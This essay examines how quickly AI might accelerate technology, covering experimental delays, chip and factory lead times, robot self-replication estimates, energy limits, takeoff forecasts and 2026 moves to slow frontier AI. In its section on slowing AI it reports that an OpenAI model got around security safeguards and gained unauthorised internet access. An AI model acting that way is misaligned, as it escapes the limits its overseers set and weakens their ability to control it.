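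By Amdahl's law, biological research can go ten times faster only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time the research takes now. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one, because experiments have a fixed delay and a certain number of them must be done in sequence. After that delay, results from many parallel projects could arrive together.

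One view is that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the benefit relative to the normal variation between patients. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 400 patients per group when d is 0.2 but only 25 when d is 0.8. A much more effective drug could therefore need much smaller trials, but these wouldn't always be shorter. If a treatment is supposed to prevent heart attacks over ten years, researchers have to wait to see how many patients have them, or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts them.

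The COVID-19 vaccines are a good test of Amodei's view, because they worked very well and everyone was in a hurry. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it 11 months later. Amodei thinks such a vaccine could have been ready in about two months. Designing it instantly would have saved two days, so most of the reduction would have to come from faster trials and decisions.

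### Disputed discoveries

Self-driving laboratories can make compounds much faster than people, but someone also has to identify the products. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its software chose recipes for compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, and its robots mixed the powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

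Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The predictions assumed that each kind of atom sits in its own place in the crystal, but in real crystals different kinds often share places at random, and many of these disordered versions were already known. Leeman and colleagues also found that the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable. The A-Lab team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The work does show that robots can carry out this kind of chemistry around the clock, but the claim of 41 discoveries is not a sound basis for estimating how fast AI could find new materials.

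Mistakes in analysis matter more when a laboratory tests more candidates. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is a real discovery, and the analysis flags every real one but also 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, it will flag about 60, of which only ten are real. People then have to check all 60, which can take longer than making them.

A predicted material must also prove useful. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a list of about 380,000 crystals that its program GNoME had predicted to be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through them in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

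It can also be hard to tell how much credit an AI deserves for a discovery. Suppose biologists study an enzyme for four years, then give their findings to an AI, which works out what the enzyme does within a day. The four years of earlier work should also count toward the time the discovery took.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, used its AI system Robin to look for a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. It proposed ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for another eye disease. The project took about two and a half months, but it tested the drug only on cells, so the slowest part of the work is still to come.

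### Learning from use

Some knowledge comes only from using a technology in the real world, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasised in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discuss the example of self-driving cars. Developers have to test the cars on real roads to find out where they fail. That takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix the faults.

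Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long it would take to test whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars would take about six weeks, but the company would first have to persuade the public to accept that many unproven cars on the road.

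*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis more broadly, arguing that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when a company develops it, and that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, even if it can improve itself. This is a strong argument about how fast technology changes people's lives, but it has less force against the claim that devices could approach physical limits, because a laboratory could build such a device long before it was widely used. Testing on the public matters most for cars, drugs and aircraft, and much less for transistors.

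### Taking one technology at a time

Cotra has predicted that a year or two after superhuman AI agents start inventing technology, they will probably have developed something like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes this and objects that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult such things would be to develop. It proposes precisely defining one technology, specifying the number and abilities of the AI workers, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it.

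Epoch AI argues that its estimate doesn't depend on modeling a superintelligence, which some object is impossible. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build a technology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, the estimate would at least show which step required more than expert ability. Epoch AI answers the objection that such forecasts never work by pointing to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. It concedes that it picked a success and that a list of failed forecasts might look much worse.

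A rough version of this method works for chips. Forethought's version of the Landauer limit is 21.5 doublings of energy efficiency away. If AI workers think infinitely fast, testing is the only remaining delay in reaching it. If engineers have to process a wafer to test each improvement, and this takes three months, reaching the limit would take 5.4 years with one successful test per doubling, or 21.5 years with four tests in a row per doubling. At the existing pace, it would take 44 to 58 years, so even infinitely fast thinking would make progress only 2 to 11 times faster.

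AI could beat this estimate by testing single transistors, which researchers can make much faster than a finished chip, or by skipping several doublings at once with a new kind of device. Progress would be slower than estimated if new devices failed more often than silicon ones, as they usually do at first. Even with a workforce of millions, a tenfold speed-up over today's pace would require nearly every wafer to succeed the first time.

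## How long it takes to build new factories and machines

After engineers design a better chip, a factory has to make it, a laboratory has to test it, and a data centre has to install and power it. With today's methods this takes about a year if a suitable factory has room for the order, and several years if someone has to build the factory first.

### From a drawing to a data centre

A chip factory prints each layer of a chip with a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* gives an average delivery time of 11 days for masks of the 7 to 10 nm generations. Part of that time is spent calculating how to distort the pattern so that it prints correctly, a step that better software can shorten. An electron beam then takes about half a day to draw the pattern.

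Next, the factory deposits, prints, etches and heats layer after layer, in many hundreds of steps. According to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, manufacture and packaging take about four to six months at TSMC, and customers have to commit to an order about six months before work starts. Wafers spend much of their time waiting for machines, and customers can sometimes pay a large premium to get theirs sooner. AI could plan the queues better, and spare machines would shorten them, but idle machines are expensive and the chemical processing would still take weeks.

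The finished chips then have to pass a reliability test, which typically runs them hot for 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If they fail, engineers correct the design, order new masks and wait months for new wafers. AI could save a lot of time by finding the mistake before the factory starts. Even if nothing goes wrong, a manufacturer that waits for the test results before starting mass production needs ten to fourteen months to get from a drawing to a large batch of chips.

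A data centre can be built before the grid can supply enough power to run it. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, but it relied partly on on-site gas turbines because the grid couldn't yet supply enough power. That year Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia, warned that the largest new data centres there might wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

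| Step | Present duration | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | about 11 days (2019) | pattern calculations | drawing and inspection |
| Manufacture and packaging | 4–6 months | queues, failed batches | chemical steps |
| Reliability test | about 6 weeks | repeats after a failure | the ageing itself |
| Power for the data centre | months to 7 years | planning, grid studies | lines, substations, permits |
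| New chip factory | 2–3 years, then 1–2 to reach full output | tracing the causes of defects | construction, delivery of machines |
| New manufacturing process with its factory | 5–7 years | research, choice of experiments | test wafers, construction |

The durations for a new factory come from C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, who added that there are "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki. Wei was answering a question about Terafab, a chip factory that Musk wants to build, so he had a reason to make the task sound hard. But TSMC's own experience is similar. Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026 that the company had finished building its second Arizona factory but planned to start production only in the second half of 2027. Chipmakers need the months in between to install and adjust the machines. Only ASML makes the most advanced printing machines, and it typically needs a year or more to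 deliver one, which it ships in dozens of containers.

Converting an old factory is quicker than building a new one. According to the newsletter Global Semi Research, TSMC aims to add 25,000 wafers a month within a year by putting newer machines into a factory in Taiwan. This works only while older production lines remain to be replaced.

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, build the capacity and reach high output. New generations arrive more often than that because TSMC works on several at once. It began mass production of N2 in late 2025 and plans to start A14 in 2028. An A14 chip should use 25 to 30% less power than an N2 chip at the same speed, or about half a doubling of energy efficiency. A larger AI workforce could develop more generations at once, but only if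 the later ones didn't depend on lessons from the earlier ones.

### The industrial explosion

These durations assume that people build the factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines how fast industry could grow if AI took over physical work as well. It describes three stages in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers and build more robots, and finally machines too small to see do the building.

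In the first stage, workers wear phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do and tells them how to do it better. Forethought estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better organisation would multiply output by another three, the gap between top firms and average ones. Office workers who have lost their jobs to AI would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. Forethought expects this one-time increase within a few years, according to the summary of *The Industrial Explosion*. If it took three years, output would double about every 11 months on average.

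The tenfold estimate is probably too high. Top firms are more productive partly because they have better machines and hire better workers, so the first two factors overlap. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* points out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so retraining office workers couldn't double the manual workforce. Without that factor, the gain is sixfold at most.

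In the second stage, the robots can do every job involved in making robots, including mining, building factories and making parts. Forethought estimates their doubling time in two ways. The first uses figures from American manufacturers, who in 2022 used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value went into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years. Forethought thinks AI management could make this two to four times faster, which gives a doubling time of a year or less.

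The other estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months. Forethought raises this to between one and two years, because the robots' earnings would also have to cover new factories and because building quickly costs more. It then halves the figure because AI would replace the expensive human engineers and managers, which again gives about a year or less.

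Both estimates use today's prices, which would be very different in an economy full of robots. The first also leaves out the power stations, roads and mines that factories depend on. In a whole economy, buildings and equipment are typically worth about three years of output, so three years may be a better starting point than 2.1. Forethought is unsure too, giving a doubling time of about a year in its main text but ending its appendix with "a few years".

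Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. It considers this loop more likely to accelerate than the others. If nobody intervenes, it estimates an 80% chance that chip production accelerates by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 50% for software. Production is more likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, while adding researchers may bring diminishing returns.

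### Flies, rats and robots

For the third stage, Forethought uses the doubling times of living things as evidence of how fast machines could copy themselves. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robots could eventually double in days or weeks. Smaller machines should copy themselves faster because they have more surface per gram through which to take in material. A cube with sides of length L has a surface of 6L² and a volume of L³, so halving L doubles the surface per gram. Drexler calculated a doubling time of under three hours for his molecular factories, which fits this trend.

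The animals show that a complex machine with a brain can copy itself in days, but they have an easier task than robots would. A fruit fly eats sugar and protein that other organisms have already made, while a robot economy would have to turn ore into steel and sand into chips. One reader mentions duckweed, a floating plant that can double in a few days. It is a fairer comparison because it needs only sunlight, air, water and minerals, though it produces only more duckweed. Another reader thinks Forethought is too cautious, since evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design. That is a fair criticism of treating biology as a speed limit, but it doesn't show that a faster machine exists.

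Forethought also estimates how short the doubling time would become before the Earth ran out of energy for more robots. It assumes that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, each using 100 watts like a human body. That is a billion times the number built so far. The doubling time at that point ranges from a few days to less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall along the way. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the fastest of these cost trends can't continue that far, and the slower ones may not either.

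### From five million robots to one billion

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a record 5 million industrial robots were working in factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Reaching one billion would take a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings.

| Assumption | Time to one billion |
|---|---|
| Growth stays at 9% a year | 61 years |
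| One doubling every three years | 23 years |
| One doubling every year | 7.6 years |
| First doubling takes a year, later ones get faster | 4 years |

The last row assumes that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, so each doubling of the stock takes 2^(−1/3), or 79%, as long as the one before. The robots reach one billion in two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling of the stock, and in five years if it doubles after every five.

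The example overstates what today's robots can do, because most of the 5 million are arms fixed to a factory floor and can't build anything without people. Humanoid robots are much rarer. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Going from 16,000 to one billion takes almost 16 doublings, or about 16 years at one doubling a year. With the acceleration in the last row, it would take less than five years, hardly longer than starting from 5 million, because the extra doublings come at the end, when they are fastest. The assumption about acceleration therefore matters more than the starting number.

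Denain and Rivière offer a check on these figures because they assume ordinary human management and leave out robots that build robots. They imagine that humanoids suddenly become able to do most manual jobs, making demand almost unlimited. Three years later, they think, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If production reached 10 million a year and then doubled every year, the total number built would pass one billion after another six years, about nine years after the jump in demand.

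A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. By contrast, a reader of *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses that factories would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Even if factories were already making 10 million a year, output would have to grow a hundredfold in that year. During the Second World War, American production grew 2.8-fold a year for fighter planes, 4.5-fold for tanks and 4.7-fold for synthetic rubber. Wartime governments didn't have superhuman planners, but even with them, a hundredfold increase would require new factories to open in weeks.

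### Parts, materials and repairs

Robots can't yet do the work. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, compares their dexterity to a toddler's, though he says they are improving rapidly. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* agrees that manufacturers could soon make hundreds of thousands of humanoids, but objects that none is capable, efficient and safe. Sales figures support this. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* reports that companies bought only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them to collect training data for AI. Carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten. The robots' current limitations affect when an industrial explosion could begin more than how fast it would go afterwards.

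After dexterity, the next constraint on humanoid robots is the supply of parts. Denain and Rivière compared the parts in a humanoid with world production of each. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. If every reducer of the scarcest types went into humanoids, there would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as were built in 2025. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand.

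Factories for robots are quicker to build than factories for chips. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after work on the site began, but a comparable plant in the West usually takes two years or more. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's largest.

Robots also contain chips, and a chip factory takes three to five years to build and bring to full output. The robot economy could still double every year, but if a new factory takes three years, builders would have to start enough of them each year for an economy eight times as large as the present one. The same applies to mines. A large share of the economy's labour would have to go into projects that aren't yet producing anything, and an unforeseen shortage would take years to correct.

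Rare-earth magnets for robots would be harder to supply than steel. A billion robots weighing 70 kg each would contain 70 million tonnes of material, less than 4% of the steel the world makes in a year. But many designs use a few kilograms of rare-earth magnets in their motors. At 3 kg each, a billion robots would need 3 million tonnes of magnets, roughly ten years of present output. Engineers could use motors without such magnets, but the motors would be heavier or less efficient. Forethought argues that resource shortages in general have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. But those economies took decades to double in size, which left time for new mines to open.

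Robots also wear out. Suppose robots can build new ones fast enough to double their number every year if none break. If a robot lasts five years on average, replacing the old ones raises the doubling time to about 17 months. If it lasts only two years, the doubling time rises to 3.6 years. The durability of robots therefore matters almost as much as their cost, but Forethought's estimate from factory values leaves out this wear.

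Another reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objects that solar power would limit how fast robots and factories could multiply. A panel's energy payback time, P, is how long it takes to collect as much energy as was used to make it. If all the energy from panels goes into making more panels, their number doubles every P × ln 2, or about 0.69P. Today's panels have a payback time of roughly a year, so their number could double every eight months at best, with no energy left for anything else. If half the energy goes to robots and factories, the doubling time is 17 months. Others reply that fusion might replace solar power, and that duckweed collects enough sunlight to copy itself in days. The limit therefore comes from today's panels, not from physics, but someone would have to invent better panels before solar-powered robots could double every few weeks.

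### How much energy there is

At 100 watts each, the first billion robots would need 100 gigawatts, only about 3% of the world's present electricity generation. Computing could eventually use far more.

Forethought uses the energy available to run AI chips to estimate how far their number could grow. It estimates that data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounts for 10 to 20% of this, so AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. That share could grow about 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply another 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could give AI 300,000 times as much energy, which Forethought gives as about five orders of magnitude.

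The starting share agrees with official figures from that time. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 in 2030. If AI used 15% of data centres' electricity in 2024 and causes all of the growth, its consumption will have risen almost tenfold by 2030, or about one of the five orders of magnitude.

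The factor of 3,000 is much more doubtful. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and 3,000 times that is 6% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Solar panels that turn a quarter of the light into electricity would have to cover more than the world's entire land area. Covering a twentieth of the land would provide roughly 100 times today's electricity, which reduces the room for growth in AI chips on Earth from five orders of magnitude to about four.

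All the energy that computers use ends up as heat, but how much this warms the planet depends on the energy's source. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) note that solar and wind power redirect heat that the Sun delivers anyway, while fossil and nuclear fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. They warn that the Earth can get rid of only a limited amount of extra heat, but they represent that limit with a symbol in an equation and don't estimate its value.

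People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or roughly 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap roughly 3 watts per square metre. If people used 75 times as much energy as now, all of it from nuclear fission or fusion, the waste heat alone would warm the planet about as much as those gases do. At 3,000 times present use, it would add about 120 watts per square metre, half as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Because the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, the planet would have to warm by nearly 30 °C to radiate the extra heat, even before counting melting ice and other effects that would add to the warming.

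Solar power avoids most of this problem, but panels still add some heat because they are darker than desert sand and absorb light that the sand would have reflected. To keep Earth's temperature tolerable, large-scale computing would therefore have to run mainly on sunlight or move off Earth.

The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Forethought estimates that collecting all the Sun's light with panels in space would add another nine orders of magnitude. Computers are hard to cool in space, as Zhu and Zhu note, because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so all of it has to leave as radiation. At 27 °C, a surface radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need roughly a square kilometre of two-sided radiator. Building enough of these data centres to use the Sun's whole output would break no known physical law, but nobody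 has built a one-gigawatt data centre in space.

### Adding up the headroom

Forethought combines energy with its estimates for chips and software. The amount of effective compute at any time is

energy supplied per second × operations per joule × software efficiency

Because these factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Software could contribute about 12, chip technology 6 and chip production 5, for a total of 23 on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. Forethought estimates that if more effective compute keeps improving AI as it has so far, 23 orders of magnitude would be worth about eight jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 32 about eleven.

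Less generous assumptions give a much smaller total. Software may have only about 10 orders of magnitude of improvement left, chips about 3.5 if they have to store bits reliably, and production about 4. On Earth, that adds up to 17.5 orders of magnitude, which would still multiply effective compute by more than 10¹⁷.

The sum gives the size of the increase but not how long it would take. Twenty-three orders of magnitude are about 76 doublings. At one doubling every three months, roughly the recent pace for effective training compute, they would take 19 years. They would take 76 years at one doubling a year, and 76 days at one a day, which Forethought suggests as a theoretical maximum.

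The three parts would also advance at different speeds, because their delays range from months for software to years for new factories. The five orders of magnitude from chip production would require about 17 doublings of factories, power supply and everything that supplies them. Forethought tentatively puts the first self-building robots at one doubling a year. At that rate, the gains from chip production would take about 17 years, and the nine orders of magnitude from the rest of the Sun's light would take about another 30.

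## What forecasters expect and what people could slow

The doubling times for robots and factories apply from the day AI can run them, so they don't give calendar dates. To predict when a later technology will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate both when superhuman AI will arrive and how fast technology will advance after that. These estimates are largely independent, since someone could expect superhuman AI next year but slow change afterwards, or expect it decades from now with fast change afterwards.

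Most surveys ask only when superhuman AI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the wording of the questions must account for much of the 69-year gap.

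In an earlier survey, from 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely technological progress was to become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, after machines reached human level. The median answers were 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty.

Models that forecast when superhuman AI will arrive are also sensitive to their assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model because one uncertain parameter can move the date when AI takes over coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether doubling the length of tasks AI can complete gets easier or harder. METR's own model doesn't cover what happens after AI research is automated.

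### 118 years of research in 13 months

The best-known forecast of the pace comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025. Its *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that the scenario assumes will exist in March 2027. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many copies of this AI as it has researchers, and each copy would finish programming tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best programmer. The forecast ends with superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

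Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path into three steps. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need with no help from AI and no additional computing power, and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Median date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | rises from 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
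| To an AI vastly better than the best AI researcher | 19 years | rises from 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | rises from 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The middle estimates add up to 118 years of human work, which AI would finish in about 13 months. The initial speed-up is only fivefold, even though coding becomes about a hundred times faster, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. The forecast assumes that all the progress comes from better software, so factories don't delay it.

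The later steps are mostly guesswork. The 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

Their group's December 2025 model predicts a slower median pace. It focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Lifland himself gives a 30% chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 60% in under three years. Both figures are higher than the model's (26% and 43%), mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

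In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) accounted for the time needed to retrain models with each new algorithm, which lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress after automation.

The August update also estimates that AI has been advancing at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. That is a good result for a scenario written in early 2025, but it supports only the part that has already happened, not the predicted year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a November 2026 METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, whereas the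 takeoff forecast starts from a fivefold speed-up.

### Twenty years at most

The LessWrong essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* forecasts a much slower path. The author expects an early form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, between 2028 and 2032, but thinks these systems will learn slowly. They might reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but they would have to train a new model to acquire a deep new skill, and that takes weeks or months. Faster reasoning wouldn't shorten the training much, because most of that time is spent on computation.

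More chips would shorten it, but the essay predicts that growth in computing power will slow around 2032, as chipmakers run short of printing machines and skilled workers. The next large increase would depend on robots. In its forecast, AI makes robots widely useful by 2030 to 2034, and industry takes three to five years to switch to making them. If robot industry then doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and so does the supply of computing power. By 2044 to 2050, research that would have taken centuries takes months, and AI finds whatever new method superintelligence requires.

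This is an upper bound. The author gives a 50% chance that the rapid phase starts by 2032, because someone could find the missing method at any time. One reader objects that investors would see the demand for robots coming and start building earlier, as they did with data centres. Early investment would shorten the time it takes to convert industry, but it wouldn't speed up learning.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. That is a different end point from the AI Futures Project's, because a superintelligence could in principle exist in a laboratory in 2028 while most hospitals still worked as they do now. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would give an AI as much power over the world as the project expects.

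The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, looks ahead only to 2030. It says AI progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Even informed people who agree on the present evidence can therefore accept nearly the whole range of forecasts.

| Forecast | Starting event | End point | Time between | Main assumption |
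|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | superhuman coder, March 2027 | superintelligence | about 1 year | AI speeds up software research up to 2,000 times |
| Lifland's estimate in the AI Futures Project model | automated coding | superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | AI's research taste improves quickly, and AI helps with chips |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | AI progress ten times as fast | about 1.5 years | r stays above 1 and nothing else holds research up |
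| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | self-improving AI, 2028–2032 | superintelligence by 2050 | 16–18 years at most | AI learns slowly until robots build more computers |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | gradual spread of AI, with no single start | large economic and social effects | decades | people and institutions adapt slowly |

### From superintelligence to a device

All these forecasts predict either a more capable AI or a general change in society, so none gives a date for a technology near a physical limit. Chan and colleagues mention atom-by-atom manufacturing but give no year for it. Cotra expects something like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of superhuman AI starting to invent things. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and expects nanoscale robots in the human body in the 2030s. Neither Cotra nor Kurzweil gives a schedule for the experiments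 and machines that would have to come first.

Estimating when chips would near the Landauer limit requires combining separate estimates. If testing wafers is the only delay, the remaining 21.5 doublings of energy efficiency would take 5.4 to 21.5 years, depending on how many tests each doubling needs. If superintelligence arrived in April 2028, chips would reach Forethought's version of the limit between 2033 and 2049. If it arrived in 2050 instead, ordinary progress might already have achieved 9 to 12 of the doublings, and AI would complete the rest between about 2052 and 2063. Without any acceleration, chips would reach the limit between 2070 and 2084.

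The arrival date of superintelligence and the number of tests needed per doubling affect the earliest date about equally. Arrival in 2050 instead of 2028 delays it by 19 years, and needing four tests per doubling instead of one delays it by up to 16. The later dates assume that ordinary progress continues beyond what silicon allows, which may be too optimistic.

### Permits, lawsuits and public opposition

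People can slow technology by regulating products, which slows the use of inventions, and by limiting AI, which slows the research that leads to them.

Approval rules mostly affect how a technology is used. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Liability works less directly, by giving a company that expects to pay for accidents a reason to test its product for longer or keep it off the market.

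Public opposition can last longer than either. In 2000, scientists announced golden rice, a genetically modified crop that supplies the raw material for vitamin A. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing only in 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024 after campaigners sued. Early versions contained too little of the nutrient, which caused part of the delay, but opponents also fought the crop for most of that time.

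People can also remove these obstacles when they want something badly enough. US regulators authorised Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the company applied, although they usually take about 8 to 12 months to review a new drug. The government had also shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits. Current review times are therefore a poor guide to how long regulators would take in an emergency or a race with another country.

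A laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to build a more efficient transistor, so these rules would do little to stop a first device from approaching a physical limit. They matter more for the factories and data centres that produce and use such devices in bulk. The monitoring project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opposition had helped to block or delay by March 2025. But developers can often move a project to another town, so this figure overstates the computing power that opposition prevented.

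### Slowing AI on purpose

In 2026, AI companies began to delay their own work. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, it paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The same month, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

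Anthropic followed in November by postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which could roughly double the 13 months in the takeoff forecast. The real delay would be shorter, because the previous model could continue the research during each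 wait.

A fixed wait between generations has an advantage over a general request to go slower because it doesn't shrink as AI thinks faster. The year of building and testing that keeps Yudkowsky's series from summing to four years doesn't shrink either. The faster companies could otherwise produce each generation, the larger the share of their time they would spend waiting.

Amodei's proposals for legislation go further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He would not exempt AI companies from civil liability. He prefers limits based on a model's capabilities to limits on computing power, but proposes no specific thresholds. He thinks voluntary measures are not enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

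OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards required before each further step. Such limits would slow technology less than they would slow AI, because they would cap how intelligent each system is, not how many copies a company runs. Millions of copies of an AI as good as the best human experts could still do a lot of research on chips, batteries and drugs.

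The US government has so far been unwilling to impose a slowdown. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". That may change. Lotz writes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing.

### Competition and agreement

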